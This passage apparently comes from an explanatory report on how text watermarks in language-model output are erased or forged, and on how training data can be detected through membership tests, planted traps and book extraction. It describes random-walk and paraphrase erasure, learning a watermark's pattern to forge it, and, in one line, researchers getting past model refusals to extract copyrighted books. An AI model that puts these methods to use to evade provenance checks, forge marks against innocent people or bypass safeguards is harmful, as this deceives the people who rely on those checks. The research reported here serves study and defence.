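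The new text has to be as good as the original, but it doesn't have to mean the same thing. A student with a watermarked essay on the causes of the First World War, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes a different argument.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally good essays and the provider's key marks 10 of them, including the student's. If a long enough walk is equally likely to end at any of the 1,000, the student has a 99% chance of ending with an unmarked essay. The key can't affect where the walk ends because neither oracle uses it. The provider could lower that chance by marking 500 of the essays, but the detector would then flag about half the good essays that people write themselves.

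The formal theorem covers any watermark with a false-positive rate of at most $\epsilon_{pos}$, so that a randomly chosen key has at most that probability of flagging any given text. The perturbation oracle must have a probability of at least $\epsilon_{pert}$ of returning an answer that is no worse. The walk must be able to get from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and it must not get stuck in a repeating cycle. These last two conditions have to hold for every prompt and every quality threshold from $q_{min}$ upwards, where $q_{min}$ is the lowest median quality of the marked answers to any prompt. The attacker can then turn a marked answer $y$ to prompt $x$ into a new answer $y'$ such that

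$$\Pr\left[\text{Detect}_k(x,y') = 0 \ \text{ and } \ Q(x,y') \ge Q(x,y)\right] \ge \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \approx \frac{1-\epsilon_{pos}}{2}$$

Here $\text{Detect}_k$ is 0 if the detector with key $k$ finds no mark, and $Q$ is the quality score. The number of changes the attacker needs is at most proportional to $t_{max}/\epsilon_{pert}$. The mixing time, $t_{max}$, is the number of steps the walk needs, on the slowest prompt, before its end point hardly depends on its starting point.

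With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The formula divides by two because the conditions cover only answers of at least median quality. If the conditions also hold for worse answers, the success rate approaches $1-\epsilon_{pos}$, or 90%.

The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark the provider uses. If a prompt has only one good answer, the walk has no other answer to move to, but such a prompt also leaves no room for a watermark. A bigger limitation is that the theorem puts no upper limit on $t_{max}$, so an attack that is certain to work eventually could still take far too long to be useful.

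### The attack on Llama 2

To show that the attack could work in practice, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues ran it on the green-list scheme and two others. They had Llama 2 7B continue news articles for 200 tokens, then used a weaker model, T5, to repeatedly replace short passages of the text. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, rejected changes that made the text worse, and GPT-3.5 could check for errors that the reward model missed.

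| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's comparison with the original (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with the previous tokens | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| One fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Fixed list of secret random numbers | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three final scores are too low to count as a match even at a threshold that would wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. A comparison judged by GPT-4 showed little loss of quality, but it favored the attack because it covered only texts whose marks the attack had removed and counted slight preferences as ties.

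T5 couldn't have written equally good texts by itself. GPT-4 compared 40 of T5's own continuations with Llama's and rated Llama's much better every time, so the quality checks seem to have been essential. A similar attack on image watermarks repainted small squares of the images 100 times. It raised the average p-value from below 0.00002 to 0.06 for one watermark and 0.21 for another.

### Do the assumptions hold for real text?

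In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether real attacks come close to what the proof assumes, without disputing the proof itself.

The researchers tested mixing by generating two answers to the same prompt, starting a walk from one of them, and asking a language model which answer the edited text came from. If the walk had mixed fully, the model could only have guessed. They ran 4,555 tests, with up to 1,000 changes per walk. Llama 3.1 70B failed to identify the origin in 53 tests. GPT-4o identified it in all but four of those, and o3-mini identified it in the last four, so every text was still traceable to its origin.

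This is strong evidence that the walks hadn't mixed. But an essay can lose its watermark while keeping the original's topic and structure. The theorem uses full mixing to guarantee success, and an attacker may succeed without full mixing.

The researchers also collected 795 human judgements on whether an edited text was as good as the original, and used them to test automated judges. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o they had trained for the task, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of real positives it finds. A judge like this will approve some harmful edits, and the damage can build up over hundreds of steps.

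Researchers tested seven ways of editing text to remove three watermarks. The edits removed the mark 26.1% of the time on average. Volunteers reviewed 289 of the texts that had lost their marks and judged only 117 to be at least as good as the original. Counting only edits that preserved quality lowers the average success rate to 10.5%.

Those averages include methods that rarely worked, such as replacing single words, and an attacker would choose a better one. The table shows the method that did best against each watermark after human review.

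| Watermark | Best way of editing | Mark removed | Mark removed without loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list chosen by previous tokens | Replace short passages | 32% | 23% |
| SIR, a green list chosen by the meaning of earlier text | Rewrite one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive, which marks only tokens with several likely alternatives | Rewrite the whole document repeatedly | 45% | 18% |

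Reviewers saw at most 20 texts for each combination, so these figures are rough. Still, an attack that works a fifth to half of the time is a serious problem for a watermark, especially if the attacker can try several methods.

This is all consistent with the theorem, which applies only if its conditions hold. Slow mixing leaves the guarantee intact but can make the attack impractical. Rewriting a whole document took 213 seconds per step, so 100 steps would take almost six hours. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that rely on an unreliable judge, because its proof assumes the attacker has accurate quality scores.

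Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can always connect one good answer to another. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both be good answers to a request for a story, but a series of small edits from one to the other would probably pass through an incoherent mixture. Good answers may therefore form separate groups, which would break the formal guarantee, though an attacker doesn't need to leave a group that contains plenty of unmarked answers.

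*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality oracle is impossible for computer code, for reasons related to the halting problem, because no general method can decide what every possible program will do. But an attacker may not need such an oracle, since some changes, such as consistently renaming a program's variables, leave its behaviour the same. The paper also finds that obfuscation, or rewriting code to make it harder to read, breaks a common type of code watermark.

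### Have stronger models changed the balance?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expected progress in AI to help the attacker, because a better model is also better at judging outputs. In their thought experiment, the attacker adds an arbitrary condition to the prompt, so narrow that only one good answer should meet it. A model that could follow the instruction would have no choice between answers, and so no way to hide a watermark. Models in 2023 couldn't handle such conditions.

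The judges in the 2025 study are now old, and Harel-Canada and colleagues thought cheap reasoning models might eventually be accurate enough to support the attack. For images, *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) has already redesigned the random walk and got far better results with a fraction of the computation.

A model trained to paraphrase marked text can also erase a watermark, and may work better than a random walk. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained a small model to do this, knowing how the watermarks worked but not the keys. Using less than seven hours on one graphics processor, they evaded every watermark they tested more than 96% of the time, with little effect on the text's quality.

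*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) found the same paraphraser less damaging to some watermarks. The paraphraser had been trained to evade a fixed green list, but the detector for that watermark still kept 85% of its advantage over guessing, measured by AUC. Both results could be right, because a rewritten text can fall below a strict detection threshold and still score higher than most ordinary texts.

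Newer models can also erase marks without special training. *VOW* (2026), which introduces a watermark detector, used GPT-5.6 Luna to paraphrase marked texts. The detection rate for UPV, an earlier watermark, approached zero as the detector processed more of each text, although longer texts normally make detection easier.

Simple edits can make a watermark much harder to detect. OpenAI tested its textGrain watermark on 400-token English passages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

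People who want to erase a watermark now have the advantage, at least against the watermarks that companies use, whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. Someone with an equally good model that doesn't add a watermark can use it to write a new answer instead of erasing anything. Weak watermarks still make cheating less convenient and can help developers keep AI text out of training data.

### Learning a watermark from an API's answers

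A green-list watermark makes certain "green" tokens more common after a given context, and an outsider can measure the difference. If "cold" follows "the weather was" 12% of the time in a provider's marked text and 6% of the time in ordinary text, "cold" is probably green in that context. After many such comparisons, a forger can have another model favour the tokens that seem to be green. An attacker can try to erase the mark by having a paraphrasing model avoid those tokens.

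Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this method. They assumed the attacker knows the type of watermark and can read the API's full answers, but has no access to the key, token probabilities or detector. Their main target was a version of the green list that researchers had considered safe from forgery. This version uses the three previous tokens and the candidate token to decide whether the candidate is green.

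They collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. Using Mistral-7B as the forger's model, they produced new texts that passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time. The detector's false-positive rate was 1 in 1,000, and they counted only texts GPT-4 rated as good. They could also paraphrase a human-written text so that it carried the watermark.

The same information helped them erase marks from texts averaging more than 1,000 tokens. DIPPER, an ordinary paraphrasing model, removed the main target's mark at most 3% of the time, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time when it also avoided tokens that were probably green. An attacker who had learned the pattern could therefore both erase and forge the mark, whereas researchers had expected a trade-off in which making a watermark harder to erase could make it easier to forge.

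Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, removed the need to guess which of the previous tokens matter. Their method, Adaptive Stealing, estimates a separate pattern for every combination of positions, or eight patterns for three previous tokens. While generating text, it uses the pattern that best fits the current context. With 2,000 marked texts, it matched what the 2024 method achieved with 10,000.

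With 10,000 texts, Adaptive Stealing almost completely erased three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, whose detector's AUC fell to between 0.44 and 0.55. Its success at forging varied much more between watermarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors accepted 36% to 48% of forged green-list texts but only 4% to 13% of forged SynthID texts. The texts were only 200 tokens long, so a forger might do better with longer ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method also noticeably reduces text quality.

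Carmona and colleagues directly compared the risks of erasure and forgery. For each watermark, the table gives the best result from any of their forging methods and the result of the most damaging edit, using text from the small model OPT-1.3B.

| Watermark | What determines the secret pattern | Forgeries accepted | Detection signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed green list | The key alone | 100% | 15% |
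| Green list | The previous token | 94% | 37% |
| Green list | Several previous tokens | 5% | 93% |
| SynthID-Text | Several previous tokens | 6% | 66% |
| KeyedLex | The grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

The detectors had a false-positive rate of 5%, so forging had almost no effect on SynthID-Text. The results fit the trade-off from the previous section, in which a pattern that depends on more tokens is harder to learn but easier to disturb.

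The 5% for the longer-context green list is less reassuring. Carmona and colleagues didn't try the stronger forging methods on it, and Jovanović, Staab and Vechev had forged a similar watermark, based on the previous three tokens, 54% to 77% of the time.

### Why a forged mark can be worse than a missing one

A missing watermark proves little, because the text may come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model whose output someone has edited. OpenAI warns users of its detector about this, so a careful teacher or court should already expect some AI text to go undetected.

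A forged watermark is false evidence that a provider's model wrote a text. Someone could write a defamatory article, add the provider's mark and blame the model. In one test, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev forged marks on harmful texts using a model that refused only 4% of harmful requests, while the model they were imitating refused all of them. A watermark that includes a customer's identity would be even more dangerous, because a forger could use it to incriminate a particular person.

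Someone can be falsely accused of using a model even when the p-value is very small. In another test, successful forgeries had a median p-value of about 2 in 10¹⁹. A value that small rules out chance as the reason for the match, but it doesn't show whether someone copied the pattern on purpose. Once forging is practical, people who did use the model can also claim that someone forged the watermark.

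Pang (2024) warns that common design choices make watermarks surprisingly easy to remove or forge. In piggyback spoofing, one of the attacks that Pang and other researchers studied, an attacker adds false or harmful content to a text that carries a genuine mark. Even a genuine mark therefore doesn't show that the model wrote every sentence. Anthropic describes its watermark only as a way to determine the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text.

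For example, suppose 160 of a text's 200 tokens are green, which gives a z-score of 8.5. Inserting the word "not" could reverse the meaning of an important sentence, but it would lower the score to about 8.3 at worst. The forger can do this without learning anything about the key. A watermark that tolerates more editing also lets this kind of forger change more of the text.

### Designs that reduce the risk of forgery

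If a watermark will be used as evidence against someone, it is better for it to be easy to erase than easy to forge. Patterns that depend on several previous tokens, as in SynthID-Text, are a sensible choice for this reason, but they don't make forgery impossible. If 13% of forged texts pass, someone who publishes a hundred can expect about 13 to carry a convincing mark.

Carmona and colleagues designed KeyedLex to limit both risks. It chooses one of four secret green lists according to the mix of nouns, verbs and other word classes in the previous sentence. The detector tries all four lists on each sentence, so it can often find the mark even if someone has changed the previous sentence. But with text from Mistral-7B, the detector accepted 56% of the best forgeries, which is far too many for a test that might be used to accuse someone.

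Digital signatures, which only the provider can produce, offer stronger protection but can be very fragile. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested several watermarks against attacks that preserve a text's meaning and found that one publicly detectable scheme was fully vulnerable to all of them. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) pairs a mark that shows where a text came from with one that reveals tampering. This could help against piggyback spoofing, but honest editing might also disturb the second mark.

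Restricting access to the detector also makes forgery harder, because a forger who can query it can easily pick the best of several attempts. When Jovanović, Staab and Vechev generated five forgeries for each prompt and kept the best, their success rate rose to almost 100%. Changing keys may help less than a provider would hope, since the same researchers also forged marks successfully when the server used several keys.

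A provider that wants a public detector can keep a private one alongside it. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) tested this combination against attempts to erase the watermark. In one experiment, the attack got texts past the public detector 62.0% of the time but past the combined detectors only 29.5%. Adding a test for tampering reduced the success rate to 18.4%. Attackers who couldn't use the public detector to guide their rewriting succeeded more often even with this test in place, because an ordinary paraphrase left no sign of tampering.

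## Can a model's answers show what it was trained on?

A novelist who suspects that a company trained its chatbot on a particular novel has the book and the chatbot's answers, but no list of the training data. Evidence of training could be that the model predicts the novel's text unusually well, has learned a mark that the novelist hid in the text before publication, or reproduces whole pages. Reproduced pages are by far the strongest evidence, but models never produce them for most of the books in their training data.

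### Measuring how well a model predicts a text

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested whether a given record was in a classifier's training data. They trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training examples from its predictions on other inputs. They tried the method on models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using data that included hospital discharge records.

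Tests for language models are usually simpler and measure how well the model predicts the text. Suppose a phrase in the novel has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 20%, 90% and 1%, each given the words before it. The log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.61, −0.11 and −4.61, and they average −1.75. An average closer to zero means that the model predicted the text better, perhaps because it had seen it in training.

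But a model can also predict a list of the months well without having seen that list. Several tests try to correct for this. Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens (here, perhaps just the −4.61), on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few very unlikely ones. Zlib compares the model's result with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The best correction is to subtract the average that a reference model gives the same text. The reference model should be as similar as possible to the suspect model but trained without the text.

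All of these tests need log-probabilities for the novel's own tokens. An API that returns a log-probability only for each token the model generates doesn't supply them. If the API also lists 20 alternatives, a tester could send the novel up to each point and look for the next token in the list, using one request per token. The list would still omit the least likely tokens, which Min-K% depends on.

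With a text-only API, the tester has to either estimate probabilities by repeated sampling or ask the model questions. DE-COP uses multiple-choice questions to test whether the model picks a book's exact wording over paraphrases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No TRACE*, tried it on 12 combinations of model and dataset where the model had been trained on the data. It gave a p-value below 0.05 in only three.

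### How accurate are these tests?

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need texts that were in the training data and comparable texts that weren't. A widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a test can do well on it just by telling old text from new. On several benchmarks of this kind, classifiers that had no access to the model beat the published membership tests.

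*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups much more carefully, by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. It used OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data. A classifier given only the words then had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. Two of the 18 membership tests tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68, and one of them was Zlib, which is among the simplest. School maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

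An earlier study of the Pythia models also found results barely above chance. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the study attributed this to the models seeing most texts only about once in a huge collection, and to near-duplicates that made it hard to distinguish texts in the training data from texts outside it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much difference a single text makes. They repeated a 50-billion-token late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in some documents of their own, randomly choosing one from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The model from the developer's original run served as an almost ideal reference.

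The main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. One document in each pair was inserted into the training data once. Training on a document raised its average log-probability by 0.022 per token more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2% more likely. This gave an AUC of 0.767, but with one threshold for all kinds of document, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. Standardising the score for each token and setting a separate threshold for each source raised that to 31.4%. Without a reference model, the AUCs were within 0.07 of chance.

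Simply comparing the two models would have been misleading. Scientific papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.042 per token, because the new model had trained on similar papers. That is more than the 0.023 a paper gained from being inserted.

Testing many documents together works much better. With 13 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting the training at a 5% false-positive rate. It needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the reference was a public checkpoint from before the final stage. Repetition also made detection easier. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught most papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. A bestseller that many websites have copied should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure novel, and the obscure novelist is also less likely to have a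 dozen comparable works that never reached the developer.

### Can a membership test prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the problem goes deeper than low accuracy. An accuser has to show that the test would rarely flag an innocent developer. Formally, the false-positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x) \in S\right]$$

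Here $x$ is the novel, $D_0$ is the developer's training data without it, $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the test score and $S$ is the set of scores that count as proof. The probability is over all the models the developer might have trained without the novel. The accuser has only one model, doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to train more models anyway.

Most accusers would instead run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen, but the false-positive rate for those texts may differ from the rate for the novel. Suppose half of all models trained without the novel would happen to predict it well, but none would predict the comparison texts well. The measured false-positive rate would be zero, but the real rate would be 50%. The comparison texts may also differ from the novel in date or style. An accuser can reduce that problem by using texts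 from just before and just after the developer's cut-off date, but this rules out older works, and the developer may have collected its data long before that date.

Another proposal is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the books, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because publishing a book changes what other people write.

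Banaei and colleagues had a valid comparison because they flipped the coins and ran the training themselves, but an outsider accusing a commercial developer can't do either. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) instead aims to limit the share of false identifications among the texts a test flags. In the first section's example, about 100 of the 105 flagged texts were misidentified, so a limit of 10% would force the tester to flag far fewer. This would help someone screening a large collection, but they would still need comparable text, and a novelist with one book couldn't say how likely their accusation is to be wrong.

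A developer can also attack a test's credibility. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag close neighbours of training examples as training data, which a defendant could demonstrate to a judge. Some researchers have suggested that texts with nearly the same meaning as a training text should also count as training data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, showed that even under this looser definition, someone who plants suitable text in the training data can make existing tests perform much worse than random guessing.

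### Traps planted before publication

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: random strings, watermarked data and verbatim reproduction. For the first, a publisher draws one string at random from a set of, say, 1,000 and hides it in a web page before anyone collects the page. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by how well the model predicts them. If the published string is among the top $k$ of the set $\mathcal{X}$, then

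$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Because the publisher chose the string at random, a test that requires it to rank first out of 1,000 has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, no matter how the developer built the model. The test works without knowing how other models would behave. The string also has to be meaningless enough that nobody quotes it or writes about it. But ranking the strings requires log-probabilities, which a text-only API doesn't return.

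In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) put invented passages into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They chose this size because the model wouldn't naturally memorise much. Long passages repeated many times could be detected with an AUC of 0.75.

Developers routinely remove duplicates from their data, which can remove repeated traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps that vary from copy to copy. A website can hide the traps from readers but not from software that collects pages, though this wouldn't work in a printed novel. According to the paper, a determined developer could probably still remove the traps.

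*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes planting plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. The owner can then ask the model about it, which requires only the model's text answers. If the owner had picked each invented detail at random from four options, ten questions about those details would work like the trigger set in the first section. A model that wasn't trained on the passages would have about a 0.0004 chance of getting eight or more right. However, readers might repeat the invented facts elsewhere, and the publisher of a reference book might not want to print them.

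### A watermark that passes into a fine-tuned model

*Leave No TRACE* spreads the mark over a whole dataset. The owner has a language model rewrite every example using SynthID-Text with a private key, and publishes only the rewritten version. A model fine-tuned on this text learns some of the bias in word choice that the key introduced. The paper builds on a 2024 finding by Sander and colleagues, who called this effect radioactivity.

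To test a suspect model, the owner asks it questions from the dataset and collects about 100,000 tokens of answers. In SynthID-Text, the key assigns each token a 0 or a 1 in every round of the tournament, and marked text has more 1s than usual. The owner averages these values for each token, giving earlier rounds more weight. Since predictable words carry little of the mark, the owner keeps only the 40,000 tokens that a separate model found hardest to predict. The test statistic is

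$$Z = \left(\bar{g} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{4\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}\,n}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average score, $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective number of rounds after weighting. Without the mark, the average should be one half. With 40,000 tokens and 20 effective rounds, an average of just 0.502 gives a $Z$ of about 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0002. The test can therefore detect a preference far too weak for anyone to notice in a single answer.

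The researchers tried this on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In each cell, the first p-value is for a model fine-tuned on the marked data and the second is for a model that wasn't.

| Dataset | Llama 3B | Phi 3.8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² / 0.46 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ / 1.00 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 8 × 10⁻³² / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ / 1.00 |
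| Alpaca (general instructions) | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ / 0.34 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ / 0.76 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁹ / 0.77 |
| School maths problems | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ / 0.55 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ / 1.00 | 7 × 10⁻³⁶ / 0.10 |

Most of the detections are very strong, although two of the three general and medical results for Phi are borderline. The mark was still detectable after further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples, though the p-value for Llama and Alpaca rose from 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³⁶. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on two datasets marked with different keys, they could detect each dataset with its own key, and a wrong key detected nothing.

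The second numbers in the table, the p-values for innocent models, show that the formula is inaccurate, although none is below 0.05. If the formula were right, they would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about one in 200 would round to 1.00, but five of the 12 do. The formula treats every token's score as independent, but models repeat phrases, and each repetition gets the same score. In these tests the error happened to favour innocent models, though with another key it could count against them. An owner could guard against this by scoring the same answers with thousands of random keys and checking where the real key ranks, as in the ranking of random strings. The p-value would then be less extreme but easier to defend.

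The method has other limits. The experiments cover fine-tuning, in which a model goes over a small dataset two or three times. A novel among trillions of tokens of ordinary training text would leave a much fainter trace. Short or predictable answers also provide little evidence for the test. Some models learned less well from the rewritten text. Phi's answers to medical questions scored 0.50 for similarity to the reference answers after training on the rewritten text, compared with 0.62 after training on the original data.

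The biggest obstacle for novelists is the rewriting. Few would let software rephrase a novel, though a company may not mind if it rephrases customer service examples. The method also can't help with anything already published without a watermark, because a developer can use the old version.

### Detecting a model trained on another model's answers

The same test could detect distillation. If a provider watermarks its model's answers and a rival trains on them, the provider can use its key to look for the watermark in the rival model's output. *Leave No TRACE* comes close to testing this, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote its training text and the watermark passed into models from other developers. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite evidence that a test can detect such a watermark even when only 5% of the training text carries it.

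Unlike DAWN, this mark does not require deliberately wrong answers. Testing for it requires only text from the suspect model, whereas the distillation test by Huang and colleagues can require probabilities. Anthropic could now try this method with its own watermark, which was introduced too late for the distillation campaigns the company reported in September.

A rival can weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers or mixing them with a lot of other data. The watermark is also faint in computer code and factual statements, which may be what the rival wants.

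A positive result could show that a developer trained on watermarked text, but not whether the text came from a web page, a reseller or thousands of fake accounts. People post a great deal of AI-written text online, so a developer that collects web pages in good faith will train on some of Claude's answers. If a company secretly forwards questions to Claude, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, the answers would carry the original watermark at full strength, which should make forwarding easier to recognise than distillation.

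### Books that models can recite

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model 50 tokens of a known text and checking whether it continues with the next 50. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the probability of an exact continuation:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

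Here $z_t$ is the passage's $t$-th token. Even if a model gave every one of the 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the exact continuation would appear only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if the probability of the exact continuation was at least 0.1%. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated how much of the book fell within a memorised passage. The method needs the model's probabilities, so they tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection.

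Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers got it to generate a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from a very short prompt. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so an average would have hidden these cases.

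They also checked books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the passages they tested in one 2025 novel all had probabilities at least a trillion times lower than the threshold.

Commercial APIs don't give outsiders these probabilities, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues used only the models' text output in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). In August and September 2025, they tested four commercial models on 13 older books. They gave each model only a short passage from the start of a book and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

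| Model | Refused at first? | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers got past the refusals by attacking the models' safeguards. They used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't show which one had memorised the most. Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract, and most of their attempts produced 10% of a book or less. But Claude reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of which were still in copyright in the United States. The four models are now old, and their developers may have strengthened the safeguards since.

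### Why success and failure are so unequal

A long, exact match is strong evidence because a model that wasn't trained on the passage could have continued it in many other ways. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. If each of 50 tokens had two equally likely options, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations, and someone who tried 10,000 prompts would have about a one in 100 billion chance of a match by luck. Real continuations aren't equally likely, so this is only a rough guide, but the passages Ahmed and colleagues found were often far longer than 50 tokens.

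A match between a model's answer and a passage in a book proves only that the model was trained on that passage, not on the whole book. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, Phi 4 could complete a few passages from a copyrighted book, although its developer didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. The passages were quotations from the Bible and a famous speech by Barack Obama, which were very likely in its training data from other sources.

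Failure to extract a book is much weaker evidence about whether a model was trained on it. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. At a stricter threshold of 1%, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 91% of the Harry Potter book but less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*.

Safeguards on a commercial model protect authors from copying, but they can also hide what the model has memorised, which is authors' best evidence that it was trained on their work. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first Harry Potter chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues got more of the book by starting again from each later chapter. The same request could fail at one time and succeed at another. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material.

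### When a match is too short

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning and copyrighted books, reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. For *Gone Girl*, its coverage measure rose from about 6% before fine-tuning to about 35% after, with each of three models.

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the measure is invalid. It counts any match of five words or more, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools matches from 100 answers to each prompt, and each prompt contains a summary about half as long as the passage. A capable model could produce many five-word matches just by expanding the summary. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported coverage was 20% to 51%, although no single answer matched its passage for more than 20 words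 in a row.

The study didn't try the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how much coverage arises by chance. It did test models fine-tuned on artificial stories and described extraction in that test as near zero, although GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

Cooper co-wrote both book studies above, so has a stake in their stricter standard, but the objection seems right. Some of the evidence is still useful. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier. Cooper wrote the critique because people involved in copyright cases were planning to rely on the headline figures.

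### Can an output watermark hide training data?

In *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation and Hide Training Data?*, Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues (2024) found that watermarking a model's output may help stop it from generating copyrighted text, but also makes membership tests less effective. A provider that watermarks its model's output could therefore unintentionally make its use of protected works harder to detect.

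A green-list watermark can make a model less likely to reproduce text it has memorised. Suppose a model has memorised a passage and gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 99%. It will reproduce all 50 tokens about 61% of the time. If half the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark adds 2 to the logits of green tokens, the rate falls to about 31%, because roughly half the passage's tokens will be red.

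The watermark adds noise to a membership test. In the earlier example of "starts" and "begins", the log-probability of the green word rises by about 0.6 and that of the red word falls by about 1.4. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average effect of training on a document once was only 0.022 per token. Much of the noise will cancel out over a long text, but what remains can still hide such a small effect.

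The problem should be smaller with a watermark like SynthID-Text, because the server could still report the model's original probabilities, and a word with a probability of 99% would nearly always appear anyway. This kind of watermark could still interfere with TRACE, because the host's key would influence word choice wherever the model is uncertain, and the owner of a marked dataset looks for traces of a different key in those same positions.

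## When is evidence from beyond the API needed, and how can it be given?

If a chatbot fails to recite a novel, more prompts may not show whether the developer trained it on that novel, but a search of the training data could. Developers might refuse such a search because their data and weights are valuable and the data may include private information.

### How much access does an auditor need?

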